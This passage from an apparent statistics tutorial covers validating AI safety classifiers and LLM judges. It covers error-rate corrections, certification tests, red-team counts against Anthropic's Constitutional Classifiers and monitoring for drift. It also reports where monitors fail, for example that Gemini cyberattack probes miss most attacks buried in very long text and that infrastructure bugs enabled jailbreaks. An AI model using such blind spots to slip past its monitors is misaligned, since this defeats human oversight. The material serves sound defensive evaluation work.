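Here $J$ is the judge's Youden index, its sensitivity minus its false positive rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for LLM judges. The team estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a calibration set with human labels, containing $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless cases. If the judge then labels $n$ new cases, the variance of the estimate is approximately

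$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\dfrac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 flagged exchanges and calls 14% of them harmful. On 200 harmful and 200 harmless calibration cases, its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 95%. The corrected harmful share is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10.6%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. About 92% of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 200 harmless cases. With 350 harmless and 50 harmful cases instead, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points for the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues choose the split to reduce this error, after a pilot with about ten cases of each kind.

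To compute their confidence interval, they add one correct and one incorrect judgment to each calibration group. Without this adjustment, a judge that happened to make no mistakes on a small calibration set would appear to have error rates of zero.

The correction is too imprecise to be useful when harm is very rare. If one unflagged exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a judge with 99% specificity will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful exchange. With 1,000 harmless calibration cases, the standard error of the corrected share is 0.35 percentage points, about 350 times the true share.

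The estimate can also be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an LLM that classifies pairs of items from scientific reviews as similar or not. The LLM's specificity was 91 out of 94, so the formula gives a negative value whenever the LLM labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. The paper replaces these negative values with zero. In a harm estimate, such a zero would mean only that the judge's false alarms could account for everything it flagged.

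A weak judge makes the correction unstable too. The correction divides by $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so the variance grows as $1/J^2$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also shows that a judge's calibration for one model can be wrong for another. Two judges marked exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, $J$ was 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's with one judge, and 0.09 and 0.38 with the other. In one comparison that used the same calibration for both models, the corrected results ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

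Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the share of harmful cases differs between the calibration set and the new cases, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results are evidence that these error rates often change. They could also change when a team compares two classifiers. If the new classifier raises false alarms on a different kind of text, a judge calibrated on the old classifier's false alarms may be much more or less accurate on the new ones.

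### A small trusted set and many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for correcting predictions with a labelled sample, also works with an LLM judge and doesn't need separate estimates of the judge's two error rates. The judge labels a large set of cases, and both the judge and people label a trusted sample drawn at random from the same traffic. The estimate is the judge's harm rate on the large set minus the difference between the judge's rate and people's rate on the trusted sample. Suppose the judge labels 13% of 100,000 flagged exchanges harmful. In a trusted sample of 500, it labels 60 harmful and people label 50 harmful. The judge's rate on the sample is two percentage points too high, so the estimate is 11%.

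The standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the 500 human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ shrinks the judge's contribution when its labels are unreliable. Fiedler writes it as

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{cal}}+\lambda(\hat p_{\text{test}}-\hat p_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\bar y_{\text{cal}}$ is the share that people label harmful in the trusted sample, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's rates on the large set and the trusted sample. The weight $\lambda$ minimizes the variance. In the example, it is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 10.6% and an error just under one point. That is about as precise as 970 human labels alone.

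*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a closely related estimator that replaces each judge label with the chance that a person would call the case harmful. In the example, that chance is 40/60 for cases the judge labels harmful and 10/440 for cases it labels harmless. Averaging these chances over the large set also gives 10.6%.

A poorly chosen trusted sample biases these estimates. If people label only the cases that looked suspicious, the judge's average error on them won't match its error on the rest. Adding more machine labels won't fix the estimate unless the team also corrects for the unequal selection. For this reason, Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen when the calibration set contains a different share of harmful cases than the traffic. If the trusted cases come from the same traffic, prediction-powered inference is usually better because it is more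 precise and relies less on the judge's error rates staying constant.

Neither method solves the problem of rare harm. Both work better on flagged traffic, high-scoring exchanges and red-team results, where harm is common enough for people to find some.

### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Sometimes a team cares less about the exact value of a failure rate, such as the share of red-team attempts that produce harmful answers, than about whether it is below an agreed limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this that uses an imperfect judge. The test assumes that the true rate is at or above the limit $\alpha$, and certifies the system only if the data contradict that assumption.

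1. People label a small calibration set, which the judge labels too. This gives the judge's true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $u$.
2. The team converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's rate, $\alpha' = u+(t-u)\alpha$.
3. It subtracts a margin for chance:

$$c = \alpha'-z\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\alpha^2\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{u(1-u)}{m_0}}.$$

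4. The judge labels a large set of $n_J$ cases, and the system passes if the share it labels as failures is below $c$.

For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a system, $z$ is 1.645. Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge labels 10,000 cases, and the calibration set has 25 failures and 75 acceptable cases. If the judge's true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, then $\alpha'$ is 26.3% and $c$ is 22.2%. The system passes only if its estimated failure rate, corrected for the judge's errors, is below about 20.3%. With the same approximation, a test using only the 100 human labels would require a rate below 17.9%. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, a rate below 24.1% would be enough.

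This last gap, which Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap", comes from having only 100 calibration cases. They prove that the chance of wrongly certifying a system is at most the chosen 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the extra term. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may fail when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for those cases.

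The method was tested in simulations and on three public datasets. Two contained toxic comments and hate speech. For these, small language models were the classifiers and Llama-3.1-8B was the judge. The third, SafeRLHF, was used to assess answers written by Alpaca-7B, with judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The rate of wrong certifications stayed at about 5%. With a good judge, the test passed acceptable systems considerably more often than a test that used only human labels, but with a weak judge it could do worse.

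Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually passed acceptable systems even more often, though not as often as a test with known judge error rates. Feng and colleagues accept passing fewer acceptable systems because their method shows the judge's error rates, which helps a team choose a judge. A team could get both benefits by reporting those rates and using the prediction-powered test for the decision.

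The test still depends on correct human labels. Feng and colleagues treat those labels as the truth and leave human disagreement to future work, so any mistake the raters share carries over into the test's certificate.

They also derive when the judge is worth using. For a true failure rate $\theta$ and large samples, their test is more powerful than human labels alone if

$$(t-u)^2 > \frac{\alpha^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{\theta}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{u(1-u)}{1-\theta}}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

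This is very demanding for rare failures. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, the limit is twice that, and the judge catches 90% of failures. The judge's false positive rate must then be below about one in 22,000. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 67,000 harmless cases with human labels and no false alarms. The team could instead test the failure rate directly with about 54,000 human labels and have an even chance of passing.

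## How deployed safety classifiers have been validated

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published test results for classifiers that guard their commercial models. Each team could measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, but had to measure detection on attacks written by experts, paid testers or language models.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. One classifier checked requests and another checked responses, and Anthropic trained both on examples that Claude wrote from a list of allowed and forbidden content. To measure detection, the team generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

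The protected system stopped 95.6% of the prompts, but Claude alone would have refused 14%. The classifiers stopped about 94.9% of the remaining prompts (1 − 4.4/86), and only this second rate measures the classifiers themselves. The two rates happen to be close here, but if Claude alone had refused 80% of the prompts, the system could still have stopped 95.6% with classifiers that caught only 78% of the rest.

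If the prompts were independent, the sampling error on the 4.4% would be only 0.2 percentage points. The training data is a bigger limitation, because those examples were also synthetic and the team had rewritten some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. The test is therefore better evidence about known jailbreak techniques than about new ones.

To measure false alarms, the team used the 5,000 conversations mentioned earlier, in which the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant, based on separate error bars for the refusal rates with and without the classifiers, which is a weak way to compare them. If both rates came from the same conversations and only the classifiers differed, the classifiers could add refusals but not remove any, so the 19 extra refusals were all classifier flags. The exact 95%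 interval for a count of 19 is about 11 to 30, which puts the added refusal rate between 0.23% and 0.59%.

The human red teaming tested an earlier version than the one that produced the 0.38% figure. An estimated 3,000 hours or more went into the search by 183 active participants for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single attack that obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The later version achieved similar robustness on synthetic prompts. The two results come from different operating points, so together they don't describe the performance of one system. In a public demonstration that February, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak.

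### A month in shadow mode

For the newer system, Cunningham and colleagues again had far more harmless traffic than realistic attacks. They calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then measured how much production traffic each system flagged. The final system ran in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

| System | Flag rate in production | Rejection if every flag was false |
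|---|---|---|
| The team's version of the 2025 design | 0.073% | 1,400 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2,600 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 0.036% | 2,800 |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 0.050% | 2,000 |

The first two systems had the same target flag rate on WildChat, but one flagged almost twice as much production traffic as the other. A threshold set on public chat logs therefore only roughly predicts the flag rate on a company's own traffic, and the error differs between classifiers.

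Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025. Compared with the team's own version of the 2025 design, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. The 87% may also mix units, since the 0.38% came from a sample of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries. Even the rates in the table come from different periods, so changes in what users were asking could explain some of the differences.

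In shadow mode, the classifier blocks nothing, so a bad threshold doesn't cause any requests to be refused. The team can also read the whole of a flagged response, which a live classifier would have cut off. But attackers get no feedback and have no reason to change their methods. A shadow deployment therefore can't show how well the classifier would detect attacks once they do.

It also leaves recall unknown. Let $F$ be the flag rate. Rearranging the identity from the first section gives

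$$f = \frac{F-\pi\varepsilon}{1-\pi}.$$

If a classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges and one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million exchanges will produce 5,000 flags, of which at most 100 can be correct. The false positive rate must therefore be between 0.049% and 0.050%, whether the classifier catches all the harmful exchanges or none. When harm is this rare, the flag rate measures false alarms well, but recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

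Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. The two rates are nearly the same if harmful queries are very rare, but someone would have to read a sample of the flagged queries to confirm that. The paper doesn't report what share of the flags were correct. It also doesn't report the number of queries in the month, so readers can't calculate the sampling error, though it is probably tiny on a busy service.

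The cascade needs to be checked separately, because the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the second classifier never processed the rest. A team can run the second classifier on a random sample of the unescalated traffic and review whatever it flags. This would reveal some of the harm that the probe misses, but not harm that both stages miss.

Some first stages also need different labels from the system as a whole. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025), which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes a first stage that only decides whether content is related to biology. That stage is correct if it flags a harmless question about cell division, but the second stage would be raising a false alarm if it flagged the same question. Measuring the first stage's error rates therefore requires labels for topic, while measuring the whole system's error rates requires labels for harm.

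### Red-team findings as counts

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack each system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack obtained detailed enough answers to more than five of eight test questions. An answer was detailed enough if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer on criteria that a language model wrote and applied. The table adds exact 95% intervals for the rates, calculated by treating each count as a Poisson variable (the usual model for the number of rare, independent events).

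| System | Findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the intervals overlap heavily. If two systems were equally robust, their findings should divide roughly in proportion to the queries each received. The 2025 design and the exchange classifier had 15 findings between them. The 2025 design received 75% of their queries, so we would expect it to have about 11 of the findings. It had 13, and the chance of 13 or more would be 25% if the two were equally robust. The same calculation gives 11% for the 2025 design against the two-stage classifier and 15% against the final system. None of these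 differences is statistically significant, and the evidence for differences among the three newer systems is even weaker.

Together, the three newer systems had eight findings in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If their true rate were the same as the 2025 design's, a split this favorable to them would occur 4.5% of the time, or about 9% counting equally large differences in either direction. This is modest evidence that reading requests and responses together helps, and it is weaker than those percentages suggest because I chose to pool the systems after seeing the counts.

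To have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate, a team would need about 49 findings on the older system and 25 on the newer one. At these rates, that would take about 2.6 million queries on each system, more than ten times as many as the final system received.

The Poisson intervals are also too narrow, because attempts that build on one another are not independent. Before the last two campaigns, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with grading criteria. These changes could have made high-risk findings more or less common, and their effect on the counts can't be separated from that of the classifiers.

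The number of queries counted depends partly on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the programme for other purposes. A classifier that refuses more will bring more users above that cutoff, which increases the number of queries counted and lowers the rate of findings per query, even if the number of successful attacks stays the same.

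The paper also reports that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. But that system had only one finding, and the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single time drawn from the same distribution. One finding is also little evidence of how long a second would take.

No participant in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage classifier in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers working separately found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's zero count therefore reflects only what its participants could do in the time they had.

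To compare classifiers offline, the team used a larger set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, all from testers whose work had never entered the training data. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%. This doesn't imply a detection efficiency of 98.6%, because an attempt that produced nothing harmful would not count as a success even if the classifier didn't flag it, and the paper doesn't give the share of exchanges that contained harmful answers.

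The probe and the Haiku-based classifier had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Classifiers with equal refusal rates on general chat can therefore differ in how often they wrongly flag requests from scientists, the users most likely to suffer from false alarms.

### Nine test sets for the Gemini probes

Differences between kinds of harmless text are much larger in Google DeepMind's results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to recognize because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. The results informed the probes that Google now uses with its Gemini models.

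They tested the probes on nine datasets. Four were harmless: short ordinary requests, short security questions, longer security conversations, and ordinary coding requests padded with software code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The other five each contained one kind of attack: short attacks, very long attacks, attacks spread over several turns, attacks rewritten with known jailbreaks, and attacks disguised by a language model. Both the harmless and harmful sets differed from the data used to train the probes and choose their thresholds.

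| | Attention probe | MultiMax probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, short ordinary | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives, short security | 10.1% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False positives, security conversations | 3.3% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| False positives, very long ordinary | 0.0% | 82.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed harm, short attacks | 10.0% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
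| Missed harm, very long attacks | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The MultiMax probe with 20 attention heads has a false positive rate of 1.12% on short ordinary requests and 82.14% on very long ones. Its design makes this increase likely because each head takes the highest score from anywhere in the text, so a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If those chances were independent, making a request 153 times as long would raise the rate from 1.12% to 82%.

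The attention probe has the opposite problem. It raises almost no false alarms on very long requests but misses 88% of the attacks in them. It takes a weighted average over the text, so a short attack can have little effect on the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. On short texts, the two probes miss nearly the same share of attacks, and a test without long texts would not reveal either failure.

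The false positive rate in deployment depends on the mix of traffic. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of harmless traffic and has a false positive rate $f_g$, then

$$f=\sum_g w_g f_g.$$

If 1% of harmless requests were very long and the rest were short and ordinary, the MultiMax probe would have an overall false positive rate of 1.9%. If the share of very long requests rose to 5%, the rate would rise to 5.2% with the same probe and threshold. A larger sample of the original traffic would have made the 1.9% estimate more precise without predicting this increase.

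Kramár and colleagues ranked the classifiers by a weighted average of the nine error rates. They gave false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on security questions 2. The weights reflect how much the developers want to avoid each mistake, not how often each kind of request occurs, so the combined error isn't the share of traffic misclassified.

The printed test errors don't match the stated weights. Giving missed attacks a weight of 2 reproduces the printed errors to within rounding. With the stated weight of 5, the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash would be about 3.1% instead of 2.04%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from second place to fourth. The discrepancy doesn't affect the nine separate rates, which are more useful to anyone whose priorities differ from Google's.

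Some of the test sets are also small. Every reported false positive rate for security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so that set appears to contain 61 conversations. The selected probe flagged seven of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 22% for its false positive rate. That interval is wide, but the MultiMax probe's false positive rate varied far more, changing 73-fold between short and very long requests.

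Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that many of their error bars overlap. They trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the one with the lowest error on the validation data, and used resampling to estimate how often one design would beat another. The selected probe beat a design discovered by an automated search in 51% of resamples, which is close to chance, and beat the simple linear probes in every resample. This procedure accounts for random variation in training, but it resamples training runs rather than test cases, so it doesn't show whether testing on another 61 conversations would change the ranking.

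### Stronger taggers with larger uncertainties

Particle physicists train classifiers called taggers on simulated collisions and use them on real ones. The simulation is never perfect, so they count the difference between simulated and real data as part of the error on a measurement. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) compared six top-quark taggers on 3.8 million simulated test jets, half of them background.

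| Tagger | Rejection at 50% efficiency | Rejection at 80% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ParticleNet | 155.8 ± 3.8 | 20.6 ± 0.4 |
| PFN | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 14.6 ± 0.2 |
| DNN | 73.0 ± 1.3 | 12.5 ± 0.1 |
| hlDNN | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 10.36 ± 0.03 |
| EFN | 23.8 ± 0.5 | 5.74 ± 0.07 |
| ResNet 50 | 18.4 ± 1.1 | 4.63 ± 0.2 |

The reported errors combine sampling error from the test set with variation between ten training runs. They are small enough to leave little doubt about the ranking in this simulation.

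The physicists then changed the simulation by shifting the energies and positions of particles by amounts consistent with the detector's known measurement errors, removing some particle tracks, and substituting other models of how quarks and gluons turn into jets. After each change, they recalculated the rejection without retraining the tagger. They took the square root of the sum of the squared changes in rejection as the total systematic uncertainty, meaning an error that more data of the same kind would not reduce.

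The taggers with higher rejection generally had larger total uncertainties, with the exception of ResNet 50, which had low rejection and a large uncertainty. Stronger taggers probably have larger uncertainties because they use finer details of the jet, including some that are simulated inaccurately. The collaboration warns that the best taggers could therefore lose some of their advantage on real collisions.

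A shift in the data can also change how classifiers rank against each other, as happened with ResNet 50. Similar networks had performed well in the earlier comparison by Kasieczka and colleagues, which used a simplified simulation of the detector. In the detailed ATLAS simulation, ResNet 50 performed worse than the baseline tagger, hlDNN, which uses 15 summary quantities instead of individual particles. The ATLAS collaboration suggests that turning jets into images with equal-sized pixels may distort data from a detector whose cells vary in size.

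A safety team can borrow the procedure. It would freeze the threshold, then measure rejection on copies of the harmless test set that it had translated, reworded or embedded in longer documents. Suppose 40 false alarms give a sampling error of 16%, and these three changes shift the rejection by 30%, 20% and 60%. The combined error is

$$\sqrt{0.16^2+0.30^2+0.20^2+0.60^2}=0.72.$$

Without any sampling error it would still be 0.70, so collecting more cases like the original ones would hardly help.

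The analogy is limited because ATLAS can use separate measurements to estimate roughly how wrong its simulated energies could be, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much next year's prompts will differ from this year's. The sum of squares also assumes the shifts are modest and independent. When a rate changes from 1% to 82%, a single combined error would be misleading, so the team should report the separate rates.

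### Checking again after deployment

Validation results go out of date because traffic keeps changing. The flag rate is the obvious thing to monitor, since collecting it takes no extra work. On a service with a million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, the daily count would average 500, with a standard deviation of about 22 if flags were independent. A jump to 600 would clearly indicate a change, most often in the number of false alarms.

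The flag rate is almost useless for detecting new misses. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges a service receives in a period. If a new technique then adds 1,000 harmful exchanges and the classifier misses them all, recall falls from 90% to 8%, but the number of flags doesn't change.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose a monitor that looks for such misses without new labels. They train two small probes on the classifier's internal state, using examples labelled according to the deployer's policy. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for an "unsafe" verdict. If the first probe assigns an error probability $e_i$ to each of $n$ passed exchanges, the estimated share that is harmful is

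$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i.$$

This is correct on average as long as the probe's probabilities are calibrated to current traffic. Drift can break that calibration, so the monitor uses the probes mainly to raise an alarm. It counts exchanges with high estimated error and compares the counts with those from a period without drift. People or a trusted judge then label a fresh sample.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier from Meta, with ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen in training. Ten times per category, they added cases from it to a stream of ordinary test cases at a rate that rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median rate of 11.5%. By then, about 420 cases from the new category would have arrived. The monitor also raised 14 false alarms in 90 streams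 without drift. A standard test for changes in the distribution of the classifier's scores also detected the new category in all 100 runs, slightly later, at a median rate of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms.

These results don't carry over to very rare harm. A category that makes up 11.5% of traffic is over 10,000 times as common as one that makes up 1 in 100,000. Even on the data they had been fitted to handle, the probes had an average calibration error of between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points, which could completely hide a miss rate of 1 in 100,000.

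In their procedure, the team responds to an alarm by labeling 300 new cases to update the probes and another 300 to decide whether to accept the update. An update passes if recall is at most five percentage points below its value before the drift and the false positive rate is at most five points above its earlier value. If an update fails, the team can label 300 more cases and try again, up to three more times. An update passed in 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels. Recall improved in only 44 of those 79, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, so passing often meant that the drift had done little damage that the update could repair.

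The 300-case check measures recall imprecisely because only the harmful cases count towards it. Sandoval and Topcu put the standard error at three to seven percentage points. If 60 of the 300 cases are harmful and the pass mark is 75% recall, five points below the 80% standard, a system that still had 80% recall would fail about one time in eight. A system whose recall had dropped to 70% would pass about one time in four.

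In one of Sandoval and Topcu's episodes, the system's measured recall after thirteen rounds of labelling was 72.55%, below the required 76.05%, and the procedure moved on to retraining the classifier. The measured recall matches 37 detections in 51 harmful cases, so the system was probably two detections short. When Sandoval and Topcu later tested the same kind of update on 2,820 cases, it passed. They conclude that the check's small size caused the recorded failure and that the experiment doesn't show that retraining was necessary.

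If a harm occurs in one in 100,000 exchanges, a random audit of 300 unflagged exchanges would almost certainly find no examples of it. It is more useful to label flagged exchanges, unflagged exchanges with high classifier scores, and new red-team attacks, and to report the results for each group separately.

Audits also have to run on a schedule, because a monitor can fail to raise an alarm. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences in which one new category followed another, and updated the definition of normal traffic after each successful repair. In two of the sequences, the last category raised no alarm, because the definition of normal traffic already included the earlier categories and the new one didn't change the monitored counts. Since audits ran only after an alarm, there were no labels to show whether the classifier was missing the new harm. All these tests used simulated drift, in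 English and on a single deployment, so it is unknown how often this happens in real traffic.

Some changes call for a new test before the next scheduled one. A probe reads the activations of one model, so a probe trained on one version of Claude or Gemini needs to be validated again when the company replaces that version. Software updates can also call for a new test. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks even when the classifier itself worked. They recommend end-to-end testing, in which the team sends cases through the whole deployed system and checks what the user would receive.

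## A complete validation worked through

Suppose a company has built a classifier that flags exchanges in which its chatbot gives practical help with making a nerve agent. The company wants to claim that the classifier catches at least 80% of harmful exchanges and flags at most one harmless exchange in 10,000, with 95% confidence in each claim. It has already frozen the classifier and set the threshold using examples that are not in the validation set. The company and all its results are invented.

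### Planning for the chance of passing

If the true false positive rate were exactly one in 10,000, a sample of 300,000 harmless exchanges would contain 30 false alarms on average. It would contain 20 or fewer only 3.5% of the time, and 21 or fewer 5.4% of the time. So the company can make its claim if it sees 20 or fewer false alarms.

The same calculation gives the pass mark for other sample sizes. The last three columns show how often a classifier that is better than required would pass:

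| Harmless cases | False alarms allowed | True rejection 15,000 | True rejection 20,000 | True rejection 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 14% | 22% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 21% | 44% | 76% |
| 200,000 | 12 | 43% | 79% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 20 | 56% | 92% | 99.8% |

Development data suggest a true rejection of about 20,000, so the company chooses 300,000 cases.

The planned detection test uses 200 harmful cases and allows up to 30 misses. A classifier whose true detection rate is 88% would pass 92% of the time, compared with 69% for a test with 100 cases and 44% for one with 50. If the true detection rate is 85%, the chance of passing the 200-case test falls to 55%. A classifier with a detection rate of 88% and a rejection of 20,000 has about an 84% chance of passing both the detection and rejection tests.

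Biometric certification works in a similar way. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies fingerprint and face recognition for logging in. At its strictest level, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) requires the rate of wrongly accepted strangers to be below one in 10,000 at the upper bound of an 80% confidence interval, which is a looser standard than 95%. According to a note in the document, vendors probably build their systems to be much stricter than required so that they don't fail by chance.

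### The first results

The company draws one exchange from each of 300,000 users of its general chatbot. The classifier flags 15 of them, so the measured rejection is 20,000. The upper bound on the false positive rate is 0.77 in 10,000, so the company can claim a rejection of about 13,000.

The classifier also catches 172 of the 200 harmful cases, or 86%, with a lower bound of 81.3%. Both results pass. But the detection bound assumes the 200 cases are independent, both bounds depend on the labels, and the false-alarm result comes from only one product.

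### Counting attack families

Red teamers wrote the harmful cases in 20 attack families of ten, and the classifier missed far more in some families than in others:

| Cases missed, out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of families | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three families account for 17 of the 28 misses. To find out how much this matters, the company can use a formula that ISO/IEC (2021) give in their international standard for biometric testing, where each person makes several attempts. For $K$ families of equal size, with measured efficiencies $\hat\varepsilon_i$ and an average of $\hat\varepsilon$, the variance of the average is

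$$\hat v = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(\hat\varepsilon_i-\hat\varepsilon)^2.$$

The standard error is 4.7 percentage points, almost twice the 2.5 points that 200 independent cases would give. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 between cases in the same family and an effective sample size of about 54.

With 54 cases, the lower bound on detection efficiency falls to about 76%, so the claim of 80% fails. An ordinary t-interval on the 20 family averages gives a lower bound of 78%, so the claim fails with either method.

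The company could have foreseen this by assuming a correlation of 0.3 when planning. It would have found that a classifier with a true efficiency of 88% had only about a 36% chance of passing, instead of 92%. The harmless sample doesn't have this problem because it contains only one exchange per user.

### Rereading the false alarms

Two reviewers who didn't build the classifier reread the 15 flagged exchanges, mixed with 300 random unflagged ones from the same sample. They can't see the old labels or the classifier's decisions. They agree on 13 of the 15 flagged exchanges, settle the other two by discussion, and conclude that six of the 15 are harmful. They find no harm in the 300 unflagged exchanges.

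The company can subtract the six harmful exchanges from its false alarms, because the reviewers read every flag. That leaves nine false alarms in 299,994 harmless exchanges and lowers the upper bound on the false-alarm rate from 0.77 to 0.52 in 10,000. Some of the unflagged exchanges may also be harmful, but by the rule of three they make up at most about 1% of the sample, so removing them would hardly change the rate.

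The company should not add the six to its detections and report 178 out of 206. It found them only because the classifier flagged them, so they provide no information about how many harmful exchanges it missed. The 300 clean exchanges don't determine that number either, since the sample could still contain up to about 3,000 misses.

Medical researchers have made the same mistake when comparing a new test with an imperfect older one. They applied a better test only to patients on whom the two disagreed, then corrected the results table, a practice called discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against it. In its example, the two tests disagree on nine of 220 patients. Resolving only those nine makes the new test appear to detect 97.8% of cases, when it detects 86.3%. Most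 of the gap comes from six patients with the disease whom both tests missed.

The FDA adds that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement, and that an unbiased estimate also requires reliably checking at least some cases where the tests agree.

The company also can't assume that 40% of false alarms elsewhere are really harmful. It should publish the original count of 15 alongside the corrected count of nine. ISO/IEC recommend that records show both the original error and the correction, and advise against corrections that rely solely on the output of the system under test.

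Labels in the harmful set matter even more. Suppose that after seeing the results, an engineer argues that the family with eight misses was never covered by the policy. Removing it would leave 170 detections in 190 cases. The variation between families would also be smaller, so the lower bound would rise from 76% to about 82% and the claim would pass. The engineer may be right about the policy, but nobody would have raised the question if the classifier had caught all ten. ISO/IEC allow testers to discard samples only under criteria set in advance, and require them to report how many they excluded. The company should therefore keep the family in its main result and report the result without it separately.

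### A second product

The company also wants to use the classifier on an assistant for chemists. At the same threshold, the classifier flags 50 of 100,000 exchanges labelled harmless. This rate of five in 10,000 is ten times the original rate on the general chatbot, and its upper bound is about 6.3 in 10,000.

Better labels are unlikely to change this failing result. A sample of 100,000 passes only if it contains at most four false alarms, so at least 46 of the 50 flagged exchanges would have to be harmful.

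Pooling the two samples gives 65 false positives in 400,000, or 1.6 in 10,000, which is not the rate for either product. At the measured rates, the combined false positive rate would exceed one in 10,000 if the chemistry assistant handled more than about a ninth of harmless traffic. The FDA likewise recommends separately reporting results from outside a test's intended population.

### Rewording the claim

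The original claim was "at least 80% detection and at most one false alarm in 10,000". The evidence supports something closer to this:

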